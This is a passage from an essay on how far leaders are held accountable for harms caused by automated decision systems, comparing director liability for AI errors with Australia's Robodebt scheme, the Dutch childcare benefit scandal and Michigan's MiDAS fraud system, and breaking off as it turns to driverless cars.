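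AI is a harder case because few laws specify how accurate a system must be or how a company must test it. Where no such rule applies, a court may treat an AI system's error rate as a business risk. Directors who learn of the error rate and keep using the system are then exercising judgment, even if they judge badly. Each new binding rule on AI would turn part of that business risk into a legal one, which may expose directors to more liability than any change in the oversight duty itself.

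Evidence has also become harder for shareholders to get. In March 2025 Delaware narrowed the records they can demand before suing, mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. Shareholders in the first Boeing case had relied partly on emails. *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit*, in Today's General Counsel, reports that in the door plug case Zurn refused to let shareholders strengthen their complaint with documents from a parallel federal lawsuit. If warnings about an AI system circulate only in chat messages between engineers and executives, shareholders may never see them. California's ban on using an AI's autonomy as a defense wouldn't help them either, because they would still have to prove the directors' bad faith.

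Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in chest scans and is labelled as finding 95% of them. After an update it finds only 80%, and patients die because doctors miss their cancers. A board that had never discussed accuracy would be in roughly the same position as Boeing's directors before the crashes. If the directors had received quarterly reports of the decline and a plan to fix it, they would probably be safe from liability even if the plan failed. If a regulator had told them that the label was now false and they had knowingly kept selling the product, bad faith would be much easier to show.

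The chief executive's criminal risk is different, because software that diagnoses disease is generally a medical device, and selling one with a false label breaks the same law that Dotterweich and Park broke. In all three versions, a prosecutor could charge the chief executive with a misdemeanour without proving that he knew about the decline, as long as he had the power to prevent or correct it. Good board papers would not be a complete defence. If the company instead sold software that ranked job applicants, food and drug law wouldn't apply, and he could probably rely on not having known.

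## Robodebt: Australia's automated welfare debts

Australian ministers and department heads also told a public inquiry into Robodebt that they had not known. Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 and used tax records to claim back welfare payments the government believed it had overpaid. Many of the people it pursued owed nothing. The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023).

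Robodebt used simple division, not AI. Anyone could check the sums with a calculator. The government removed the officers who used to review each case before it sent out the results.

### Income averaging

Australia pays unemployment benefit by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. The tax office's earnings figures covered a whole year, so the scheme divided a person's annual earnings by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight.

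Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, or $2,000 a fortnight, and then loses her job. For the next 13 fortnights she earns nothing, reports that correctly and receives a benefit of $500 each time. Assume the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 in a fortnight. The scheme averages her income over all 26 fortnights, which gives $1,000 for each, including those when she had no work. Someone with that income would have received only $50, so the scheme calculates that the government overpaid her by $450 on 13 occasions and bills her $5,850, although she owes nothing.

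Averaging works for people with a steady wage, but many people on benefits have casual or seasonal jobs. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the government first invited people to explain the difference between the averaged figure and the income they had reported. If they could not show that their report was right, it demanded repayment. Some demands went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so people needed payslips from jobs they had left long before. In an early trial, 60% of people did not respond.

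Officers had used averaging before, but usually as a last resort, after asking the person and other sources such as employers for better evidence. They could complete fewer than 30,000 of these reviews a year. The new scheme was supposed to complete about 867,000 over three years, which would have taken officers roughly 29 years. It was also supposed to save $1.2 billion, which was possible only if averaging replaced the officer's search whenever someone failed to respond.

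### A proposal with the averaging taken out

The Department of Human Services paid the benefits and devised the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for policy and for deciding what the law allowed. In 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that using averages to calculate entitlements might not be consistent with social security law.

On 12 February 2015 Human Services sent a brief to Scott Morrison, then minister for social services. The brief mentioned that Social Services thought the law would have to change. Morrison signed it on 20 February, allowing the two departments to develop the proposal further. Officials thought a proposal that needed new legislation was less likely to go ahead, because the government depended on small parties and independents in the Senate.

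Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, then told her counterpart at Human Services, Malisa Golightly, that the government could not change how it calculated income without legislation. The next day, 27 February, Mark Withnell, one of Golightly's managers, met two Social Services officials and told them that a revised proposal would not use averaging. He had the text changed to remove any mention of averaging and to state that the way of assessing income would stay the same. A checklist attached to the proposal stated that no new legislation was necessary.

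None of this changed the scheme, whose costings were still based on averaging. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March as one of 51 proposals from the social services ministers. Human Services began a trial that year in which staff applied the averages by hand, and later automated the process.

### The Ombudsman and the end of the scheme

By the end of 2016 people were complaining publicly about debts they didn't owe. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026), in 2017 the government took $11,500 from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne, even though she had agreed to a payment plan. She told reporters she then couldn't afford medical care for her daughter.

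The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, opened an inquiry in January 2017. Wilson had believed Withnell's assurance in 2015, but probably found out about the averaging soon after Cabinet approved the scheme. When the Ombudsman's staff asked for documents, she left the 2014 legal advice out of her department's first response. The second response, on 1 March, included the advice, but with an explanation that it concerned a different proposal and that Human Services had since adjusted its plans. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson knew this was misleading. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, so every leader who later defended it could cite an independent report.

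Unwelcome opinions about the scheme did not circulate widely. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled several times in 2017 that an average could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. Human Services had hired the consultancy PwC to review the scheme. PwC gave the responsible minister a frank presentation in May 2017 but never delivered the written report its contract required, because somebody at the department had told it not to. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought the likely reason was fear that the report would leak. The presentation was safer because it was a confidential Cabinet document.

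Renée Leon, who became head of Human Services in September 2017, asked her chief lawyer in 2018 whether the scheme was lawful. The lawyer reassured her but misstated the law. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that parts of the averaging process broke social security law. The government stopped relying on averages alone that November, and conceded in the Federal Court that one woman's debt was invalid.

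### Who paid and who lost a job

Taxpayers bore the cost, and no minister or official has had to contribute. In 2020 the government cancelled the debts based on averaging, began repaying the money and settled a class action for another $112 million. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the settlement in June 2021, called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration". He said the government had wrongly claimed at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Claimants later returned to court with new evidence, arguing that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million.

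Morrison, prime minister since 2018, apologised for the scheme in June 2020, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024) records. No minister resigned over it, whereas the Dutch cabinet resigned in 2021 over false accusations of benefit fraud. Voters removed Morrison's government in May 2022, but for many reasons besides Robodebt.

The new government set up a royal commission, a public inquiry that can force witnesses to give evidence but cannot punish them. Its head, the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Albanese quotes her description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Holmes found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, and she criticised several other ministers. She referred individuals for possible civil or criminal action in a sealed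 chapter, to avoid prejudicing later trials.

The most senior official to lose a job was Kathryn Campbell, who had run Human Services from the scheme's beginnings until 2017. By 2023 she was earning about $900,000 a year advising on nuclear submarines. The Defence Department suspended her without pay soon after the report was published, and she resigned within two weeks.

In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission, which enforces officials' code of conduct, announced that 12 current or former officials had broken the code 97 times. It named only the two former department heads, attributing 12 breaches to Campbell and 13 to Leon. Neither faced a penalty, because both had left the service. Lower-ranking officials who still worked there were reprimanded, fined or demoted, but nobody was dismissed.

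Leon disputed the findings. She said that she had acted as fast as she could to persuade a government committed to the scheme, and that Morrison ended her appointment two weeks after she ordered the scheme to stop. Leon obtained the decisive legal advice, yet she was found to have committed more breaches than the department head who launched the scheme. That seems odd, but breaches vary in seriousness, so their number is a poor measure of blame.

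### The six referrals

Holmes had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a federal body that had opened days earlier. In 2024 it declined to investigate them. Its inspector then found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. A former High Court judge, Geoffrey Nettle, reconsidered the decision, and a deputy commissioner, Kylie Kilgour, began an investigation in April 2025. She heard the witnesses in private and published her report on 11 March 2026. The government released the sealed chapter that week.

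| Person | Post at the time | Royal Commission's allegation | Anti-corruption finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Morrison | Minister for social services | Allowed Cabinet to be misled | Not corrupt |
| Kathryn Campbell | Head of Human Services | Helped mislead Cabinet; stopped work on legal advice and PwC's report | Not corrupt |
| Serena Wilson | Deputy secretary, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | Serious corrupt conduct |
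| Catherine Halbert | Senior manager, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | Not corrupt |
| Annette Musolino | Chief lawyer, Human Services | Withheld legal advice, then overstated the case for the scheme | Not corrupt |
| Mark Withnell | General manager, Human Services | Misled Cabinet | Serious corrupt conduct, for misleading Social Services |

Kilgour found that Withnell and Wilson had acted corruptly by deceiving other officials, not by creating false debts. She was not satisfied that Withnell had meant to deceive Cabinet. He lied to the Department of Social Services about income averaging, but by then his staff might have convinced him that it was lawful. None of the four officials behind the proposal properly understood the rule that income counts in the fortnight to which it belongs.

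Neither Withnell nor Wilson seems to have gained anything. Withnell, a former school principal, was exhausted and worked for a manager whom witnesses described as a bully. Kilgour thought Withnell probably "gave up insisting on integrity in favour of a quieter life". Wilson had been deceived herself. She did nothing when she discovered the averaging, and by 2017 an honest answer to the Ombudsman would have exposed her inaction.

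The other officials had better explanations. Halbert had taken over the subject shortly before Christmas 2016 and was trying to work out from old emails why her department had changed its position. Musolino told Leon that a decision-maker may rely on the best evidence available. This is not a legal principle, but specialist lawyers in her department had been repeating it for months, and Musolino believed them.

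Campbell's case bears most directly on the accountability of leaders. She knew from the brief of February 2015 that Social Services wanted a change in the law, and she received drafts of the later proposal that said the opposite. Holmes thought a department head could hardly have missed the contradiction, but Kilgour thought Campbell could have. She had 34,000 staff and 58 budget proposals, was concentrating on the costs, and had left this proposal to Golightly, whose office was more than 20 kilometres away. Finn Pratt, the head of Social Services, also missed the contradiction, and nobody accused him of dishonesty.

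That comparison is fair to Campbell, but it describes an alarming system. She relied on Social Services to check the law, and Wilson at Social Services relied on an assurance from Human Services that there would be no averaging. Each department relied on the other when it signed off, and the minister relied on both.

Kilgour concluded that Golightly, acting without Campbell, had probably told PwC not to deliver its report. One of Kilgour's reasons was that nobody had contradicted Campbell's sworn denial. But Golightly, the person best placed to contradict it, had died before the Royal Commission began. Kilgour had other reasons, including Golightly's responsibility for the contract, and the conclusion may well be right.

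### No referral to prosecutors

Kilgour wrote that she would have considered it appropriate to send both cases to prosecutors if there had been enough admissible evidence. There wasn't, because the most damaging evidence came from Withnell and Wilson during her private hearings. As Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains, anti-corruption bodies can compel people to incriminate themselves, but prosecutors cannot use those answers against them in a criminal trial.

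The commission could make findings on the balance of probabilities, with extra caution because the allegations were serious. A jury would have to be sure beyond reasonable doubt, and would not hear Wilson's admission that she had probably removed the 2014 advice. Both had retired by the time of the report, so the public service could not demote or dismiss them either. The bargain made it easier to find out what happened but harder to punish anyone, which is reasonable if the public values the explanation more than punishment. Canberra Daily reports that Attorney-General Michelle Rowland told parliament all investigations arising from the Royal Commission had finished. None is known to have led to a criminal charge.

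### Why the commission cleared Morrison

Australia's Cabinet rules make ministers fully responsible for the accuracy of what they submit. Holmes relied on those rules when she criticised Morrison for not asking why the need for legislation had disappeared between February and March. Kilgour answered the narrower question of whether Morrison's conduct was corrupt, which would have required dishonesty or bad faith. A minister can be responsible to Cabinet for a department's mistake without being dishonest.

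She did not think Morrison had noticed any contradiction between the documents. Departments often disagreed about a proposal early on and resolved their differences while developing it. The February brief only permitted further work, whereas the March proposal was the departments' final advice, which ministers treated as a guarantee from the department heads. Morrison was not a lawyer. The committee met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks, and its members mostly read summaries written by the Department of Finance. Finance must have understood that the savings depended on averaging, but it raised no objection.

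Kilgour also found no evidence that Morrison had asked officials to avoid legislation. He denied doing so, and every official she questioned confirmed that he had never asked them to. She reasoned that if he had suspected a deception, he would have foreseen the political damage its exposure would cause and spoken up.

Most of this is a persuasive answer to the charge of corruption. The last argument is weaker because it depends on deceptions being exposed quickly, and this one lasted more than four years.

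The report also considers what would have happened if Morrison had asked Pratt about the change. Kilgour thought Pratt would have told Morrison that Social Services now better understood how the scheme complied with the law, and that Morrison could hardly be blamed for accepting this. But Morrison could have asked for the legal advice behind the new position, and Social Services had obtained none that explained why the 2014 warning no longer applied. British regulators fined TSB's Carlos Abarca for accepting an assurance without checking its basis. No Australian rule held Morrison personally to a similar standard, which might be too strict for a minister, who deals with far more subjects than a bank's technology chief.

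In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) welcomed the result and blamed officials for giving ministers inaccurate advice. He also said that the scheme began only after he had left the portfolio, and that Cabinet had approved a trial as a safeguard. The automated version did begin after he left, but a draft brief from July 2015, when he was still the minister, already described results from the trial. The trial was also a weak safeguard, because staff were applying the same averages by hand.

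According to Monash Lens, the case shows that ministers can escape responsibility by saying "I was not advised". But the brief Morrison signed did contain the warning. He kept his deniability because a later document contradicted that warning, and Kilgour accepted that a busy minister would trust the later document.

Murphy had written in 2021 that ministers and senior officials "should have known" averaging was an unreliable basis for debts. He added that proving they actually knew the scheme was unlawful was a different matter, and that a "stuff-up" was usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. Kilgour quoted him with approval but did not accept that Morrison should have realised the proposal was misleading. Her view is compatible with Murphy's, because he was discussing the averaging method rather than the proposal. A test of whether leaders should have known the method was unreliable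 would have put several of them in serious difficulty, but none of the proceedings that could punish them used such a test.

### Software or officials

Automation arguably hid the illegality from leaders. The proposal read like a plan for a better website, and Campbell told the anti-corruption commission that the only change was an online system that people had to respond to. Once the scheme was running, no officer had to open a file, see 13 fortnights without wages and wonder where the debt came from, so fewer people could notice the mistake and report it to their superiors.

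The evidence better supports the view that officials hid the problem with income averaging and automation multiplied the harm. Human Services averaged incomes by hand in a trial before automating the process. The method was transparent, unlike a model that learns its own rules, and lawyers had identified the problem before the scheme existed. Leaders didn't learn of it, or didn't take it in, because Withnell removed mention of averaging from a document and Wilson misled the Ombudsman. Matthias's responsibility gap does not arise, because people could foresee and control everything the software did.

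Officers also took shortcuts when they worked without software. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government later sampled welfare decisions from 2003 to 2020. Officers had spread income across fortnights, a method closely related to averaging, in 714 of 1,117 income calculations, and 457 of those files contained enough evidence for a proper calculation. The sample includes the Robodebt years, so it isn't a clean baseline, but it suggests that human review was less careful than its defenders remember. Still, at 30,000 reviews a year, human review could not have produced 433,000 wrongful claims so quickly.

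Automation also gave officials a reason to hide the problem. The scheme could save the promised $1.2 billion only if nobody checked each case, so describing it honestly would have meant asking parliament to change the law or giving up most of the savings. Officials facing that choice under a demanding manager removed the description. A leader who had asked why the scheme was so much cheaper than the old reviews would soon have learned about the averaging.

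Leaders relied little on automation in their defence. Campbell and Morrison cited delegation, heavy workloads and trust in other people's signatures, and could have made the same defence if clerks had calculated the debts. Australian ministers had sometimes faced consequences for failures. In 2010 Peter Garrett lost much of his environment portfolio after four young workers died installing insulation under a rushed government programme. That failure was obvious without a legal opinion, and the deaths happened while he was still the minister. Robodebt's illegality took years to establish, and by then Morrison was prime minister.

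### Automated decisions since Robodebt

Australian social security law already has a rule that seems to concentrate responsibility. When the head of the department arranges for a computer program to make decisions, the law treats those decisions as the head's own. The rule gives people a decision they can appeal, but it did not make Campbell or Leon personally liable for any debt.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It asked the government to consider one legal framework for all automated decisions. Under this framework, people could seek a review, departments would explain in plain language how they used automation, and independent experts could inspect the rules and algorithms. The Commission also suggested a body to monitor and audit such systems. According to Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek's *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*,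 the government accepted every recommendation, at least in principle. The government began consulting on a framework in late 2024, but no such general law appears to have passed by early December 2026.

Parliament has passed a narrower rule. From 10 December 2026, a 2024 privacy law requires organisations and federal agencies to describe in their privacy policies any use of personal information in automated decisions with significant effects. Under this rule, people could have learned from a privacy policy that a computer was involved in their Robodebt letters, but probably not that it had divided their earnings by 26.

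The changes to how government prepares decisions are more useful, and they apply whether or not a proposal involves a computer. Budget proposals must now state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on that question. Departments must also help the Ombudsman's investigations. The prime minister's department told the National Anti-Corruption Commission in February 2026 that both sets of changes were in place. If the budget requirements had existed in March 2015, Morrison's papers should have included the 2014 warning, and it would have been much harder for him to say that nobody had advised him.

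## Benefit fraud detection in the Netherlands and Michigan

Robodebt charged people with false debts. The Dutch tax service and Michigan's unemployment agency did the same and also accused people of fraud, but the consequences for their leaders were almost opposite. The whole Dutch cabinet resigned, though nobody stood trial. Michigan's governor served out his term, while the courts spent more than eight years deciding whom the victims could sue.

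### A score for every application

The Netherlands pays childcare benefit in advance and settles the amount later, once it knows what the parents earned and spent. In 2013 the tax service, which ran the benefit, began scoring applications with what Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls the risk classification model. The model was trained on past applications that staff had marked correct or incorrect, and it ranked new ones by how likely they were to contain a mistake. Staff examined the applications with the highest scores but couldn't see why those applications had scored high.

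DutchNews.nl (2021) reports that one factor in the model was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". A parent's citizenship doesn't make a childcare invoice wrong, but if staff had checked foreign parents more strictly in the past, they would have found more of those parents' mistakes, and the model would have learned to select more foreign parents for checks. The tax service should also have deleted its data on dual nationality in January 2014, but in May 2018 its systems still held such data on 1.4 million people, according to Computable.

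The score only determined whom staff reviewed, and their actions afterwards caused most of the damage. For example, a mother might receive €12,000 in benefit and have to add €1,000 of her own. If she could prove only €900 of that payment, the tax service would reclaim the entire €12,000, or 120 times the missing sum. Officials thought the law required this, and the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, agreed until October 2019.

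Staff also picked some of the victims without software. A special team investigated childminding agencies that it suspected of fraud and stopped payments to their customers as a group. In 2014 about 300 parents who used one agency in Eindhoven lost their benefit this way. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax service, told its managers in 2017 that they had acted unlawfully in that case and should compensate the parents, but her memo did not become public until 2020. Removing nationality from the model would have made the checks fairer, but a parent picked at random would still have received the same ruinous bill.

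### What resignation cost

A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath in November 2020. Several ministers testified that the warnings had not reached them. In a report published that December, the committee found that the tax service had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It also blamed parliament for passing the harsh rules and judges for upholding them.

The Dutch cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. In a letter that day, Prime Minister Mark Rutte expressed deep shame and blamed harsh rules, prejudiced conduct and a failure to listen to calls for help (Ministry of General Affairs, *Brief van de minister-president, minister van Algemene Zaken*, 2021).

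Elections were only two months away, and Rutte stayed on as caretaker. His party gained a seat, and the same four parties formed another government under him in January 2022.

| Politician | Post during the affair | What he gave up | Later post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Rutte | Prime minister from 2010 | Resigned with the cabinet but stayed as caretaker | Prime minister again, then head of NATO from October 2024 |
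| Wopke Hoekstra | Finance minister from 2017 | Resigned with the cabinet but stayed as caretaker | Foreign minister, then European climate commissioner from 2023 |
| Eric Wiebes | Junior finance minister, 2014–2017 | Left the cabinet at once in January 2021 | Left politics |
| Lodewijk Asscher | Social affairs minister, 2012–2017 | The leadership of the Labour Party, in January 2021 | Adviser to the European Commission on Ukraine |
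| Menno Snel | Junior finance minister, 2017–2019 | His post, in December 2019 | Head of the oil and gas producers' association |

The most senior men lost the least by resigning. Wiebes, Asscher and Snel each gave up a post of his own, whereas Rutte and Hoekstra resigned with the rest of the cabinet and kept doing their jobs. Even so, the affair threatened Rutte's career, and he could not have known in January 2021 that voters would forgive him.

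The algorithm probably didn't bring the cabinet down. Dutch politicians already had a custom of taking collective responsibility for a disaster, with few consequences for most of them. In April 2002, another Dutch cabinet resigned a month before an election, after a report on the failure of Dutch peacekeepers to prevent the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica.

A second parliamentary inquiry, which examined several decades of fraud policy, concluded in February 2024 that government, parliament and the courts had all been blind to people's rights. It warned that the same thing could happen again. This may be the most accurate account of the affair, but blaming all three branches of the state makes it hard to say what any one minister should have done. Amnesty International (2026) reports that governments are increasingly automating risk profiling, and cites systems in Denmark, France and the Netherlands.

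### Fines and immunity

The Dutch data regulator fined the tax service €2.75 million in December 2021 for its use of nationality data, and another €3.7 million in April 2022 over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The tax service is part of the finance ministry, and such fines go to the state, so the money moved from one public account to another.

In May 2020 two junior finance ministers reported their own tax service to prosecutors. They acted on advice from Hendrik Jan Biemond, a criminal lawyer who thought the service might have committed discrimination and *knevelarij*, a crime in which an official deliberately demands money that a citizen doesn't owe (Nextens describes both suspicions). Biemond did not assess whether any particular official had committed a crime.

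Prosecutors refused to open an investigation on 7 January 2021, eight days before the cabinet fell. The Openbaar Ministerie (2021), the prosecution service, explained that a suspicion needs supporting facts, not just the possibility of a crime. *Knevelarij*, the crime of an official demanding money he knows isn't owed, is hard to prove when the country's highest administrative court had been telling officials that citizens did owe the money. The prosecutors also found no sign that officials had acted for personal gain, according to a government note in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the state's official publications, and without that motive the officials were immune from prosecution anyway.

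This immunity comes from a 1994 Supreme Court ruling about a fuel leak at an air base. The court held that nobody can prosecute the Dutch state, partly because ministers already answer to parliament for what it does. Later rulings extended the protection to officials who carry out the state's tasks.

Victims asked an appeal court to order a prosecution. Taxence reports that the judges refused, although they agreed that the tax service had violated the foundations of the rule of law. Some of the alleged crimes were too old to prosecute. For the others, the judges thought the officials could reasonably believe they were serving the public interest, since the political climate favoured fighting fraud. Pressure from politicians therefore helped protect the officials, while the politicians defended themselves by saying that officials had not warned them.

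The Dutch constitution also protected ministers, because only the government or the lower house of parliament can order their prosecution for crimes in office. A complaint on behalf of 87 victims accused Rutte and five other current or former ministers of such crimes, according to the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security's *Brief van de Minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2021). The decision to prosecute lay with the ministers' own colleagues, and neither the government nor the lower house ordered a prosecution.

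### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency was short of money after the 2008 financial crisis. It owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor thought it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). In October 2013 the agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS.

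MiDAS compared claimants' reports with records from employers and other agencies. If the two didn't match, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Certain answers, or a failure to answer, led to a finding of fraud. *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a ruling by the Sixth Circuit federal appeals court, states that no human took part in these decisions. The agency then demanded the money back, with interest and a penalty of up to four times the overpayment.

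Fraud requires intent, and an unanswered questionnaire is very poor evidence of it. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended.

MiDAS also used "income spreading", which resembled Robodebt's averaging but covered a quarter of a year. Someone who lost a job in January and truthfully reported no income in February and March could therefore appear to have lied. A federal lawsuit ended the practice in 2017, Bridge Michigan reports. It helped that the claimants wanted the agency to change its methods, which a court can order even when officials are immune from damages.

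The agency eventually reviewed its old fraud findings:

| How the agency had reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone, first batch | 22,427 | 93% |
| By computer alone, all cases | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The first row, from the Associated Press (2017), is the source of the often-repeated 93% error rate. The other two rows come from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), which covers cases that nobody had appealed. About 34,000 of the fraud findings made by computer alone were wrong. The agency said that most of the people whose findings it reversed had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. So the error rate measures false accusations of fraud, and the share of people who owed nothing is smaller.

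The reversal rate was roughly half as high when an investigator was involved, although those cases may have been different to begin with, and 44% is still dreadful. A person who relies on a false income figure will often repeat the computer's mistake. In 72% of the reversed cases with some staff involvement, the agency had originally averaged quarterly wages, according to one official count (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017)).

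### What the director knew

Sharon Moffett-Massey became the agency's director in April 2014, six months after the launch. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's 2021 *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* cites evidence that she received updates on MiDAS every week or two, had the power to change it, and was named on the fraud forms as the person who authorised them. She testified that she wasn't aware of any real problems, only "a hiccup here or there".

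In August 2015 staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often, and she had its automatic decisions switched off. The next month a federal official warned her that an automated system was not allowed to determine fraud. She replied that her staff had searched the rules and found no such limit.

Moffett-Massey kept her post until January 2017, when the state moved her to "special projects". A Democratic leader in the legislature accused Governor Rick Snyder of waiting too long. Her predecessor, Steve Arwood, had gone on to run the state's economic development agency in 2015.

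In January 2021 prosecutors charged Snyder with neglect of duty over the poisoned water supply in the city of Flint, though the case collapsed on procedural grounds. A general reluctance to pursue Michigan's governors therefore doesn't explain why he faced no consequences over benefit fraud detection. The Flint disaster was linked to deaths, and voters could understand lead in children's drinking water more easily than a faulty questionnaire.

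### Bauserman and the state's money

Grant Bauserman received unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014, the agency told him that he had misled it and owed $19,910. He appealed on time, but the agency took his tax refund anyway in June 2015. Three months later it read his documents, found that he had done nothing wrong and gave the money back.

He and others sued the agency for damages. The agency first argued that they had missed the six-month deadline. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the six months began when the agency took someone's property, not when it sent the notice. This saved Bauserman's claim, but another plaintiff and many other victims had still missed the deadline.

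The agency then argued that nobody could claim damages from the state for a breach of Michigan's constitution. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected this argument by four votes to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). It held that people can claim damages unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government, or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. Two of the dissenters thought only the legislature could create such a claim. The third would have kept an older test that sometimes allowed damages, but would have refused them in this case.

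The state is also liable for what its employees do, whether or not they were following a policy. That helps victims, who don't have to identify the official at fault. A court can therefore award them money without asking which leader approved the system.

The state settled for $20 million in October 2022, and a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). More than 3,000 people shared the settlement, so the average share was under $6,700 before legal fees. In 2017, the agency had separately begun refunding $20.8 million.

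The agency soon agreed to pay $55 million for a similar mistake. In a later class action, workers complained that it had collected alleged pandemic-era overpayments before deciding their appeals. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic era lawsuit* (2025) lists the changes that followed, including six more advocates to help people appeal. Much of the collecting happened before the 2022 ruling, so the case doesn't show that damages fail to deter such mistakes. But no leader had paid anything the first time, and the threat of damages may worry treasury officials more than an agency director.

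### Cahoo and the officials' immunity

In 2017 Patti Jo Cahoo and other claimants tried to hold individuals liable by suing 19 agency employees and three contractors in federal court. Americans can claim damages from state officials who violate their constitutional rights, but the doctrine of qualified immunity protects officials unless the right was "clearly established" at the time. In practice, earlier cases must usually have made it plain that such conduct was unlawful.

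Leaders who adopt new technology could gain a large advantage because no court will have ruled on it yet. The Sixth Circuit refused to allow that in 2019. Officials had known since a 1970 Supreme Court ruling that they must offer a hearing before cutting off someone's welfare payments, and the judges saw no reason why using a computer should change that.

By 2021 the trial judge, David Lawson, had dismissed all the officials from the case except Moffett-Massey and Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy group. Geskey testified that he had advised against the rules MiDAS used to find fraud, but it was unclear whether he had told Moffett-Massey or Arwood.

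In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit granted both of them immunity by two votes to one. Only four plaintiffs remained by then, and none had lost benefits they were still receiving. The agency had posted or mailed notices to all four, with a right to appeal, months or years before it took any money. No earlier case had clearly established that such notices were inadequate. The majority called MiDAS "difficult to defend as a matter of policy", but said it would have ruled the same way if staff had done everything by hand.

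Judge Alice Batchelder disagreed and wanted a jury to hear the case. She wrote that the two officials "appear to argue their incompetence as an excuse".

American civil rights law also has no equivalent of command responsibility, so supervisors are liable only for their own acts. The majority could not count undelivered letters or badly staffed phone lines against two people when no evidence connected them to those failures. Automation therefore reduces a director's exposure to liability by leaving her fewer decisions to take part in.

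### What the contractors added

CSG Government Solutions managed the MiDAS project, and FAST Enterprises built the software. With CSG's help, the state had asked bidders for a system that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". The agency accepted CSG's recommendation to spread a claimant's earnings when better evidence was missing, but ignored its advice to make clear on the questionnaire that the inquiry concerned fraud.

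FAST blamed the agency and argued that FAST had followed its instructions in good faith. CSG argued that it had no control over the agency's decisions. Lawson rejected these defences at that stage, because several parties can cause the same harm, and Michigan law already required the agency's representatives to examine claims. Contractors couldn't rely on qualified immunity either, which left them more exposed to liability than the director who had authorised the forms.

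The contractors never faced a jury. *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit* (Muyskens, 2024) reports that the plaintiffs dropped the case that January. InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K* reports that the four received $180,000, which would be $45,000 each before fees if they shared it equally. Lawyers for both contractors said their clients would have won.

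A contractor gives a leader someone else to blame and, perhaps more usefully, expert advice to cite. A director who adopted income spreading could say that specialists had recommended it. But the same specialists' report is evidence against a director who ignored its advice on the questionnaire. Researchers have also run experiments to test whether the public blames a government less for an algorithm it bought than for one it built.

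In court, though, the Michigan officials won because they had immunity, not because they had hired experts. Dutch ministers had no outside supplier to blame for the risk model, and they were at least as safe from prosecution. The Dutch arrangement is harder to defend, because Dutch courts exempt the state from prosecution on the ground that ministers answer to parliament, and parliament let Rutte form another government within a year.

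Michigan has since banned fraud findings based only on a computer's comparison of records. It has also hired the consultancy Deloitte to build a replacement for MiDAS. If a future director let that system make fraud findings on its own, she would be breaking state law, even if a consultant had advised it. She might still avoid paying damages in federal court, because breaking a state statute doesn't by itself remove an official's qualified immunity.

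## Driverless cars and AI agents: when no operator is left

Cars allow a closer comparison of human and automated decisions than Michigan's fraud findings do, because the harm is usually the same, a vehicle hitting someone, and engineers have removed the driver in stages. In some cars a driver supervises the software, in some prototypes a paid employee does, and some taxis have nobody at the wheel.

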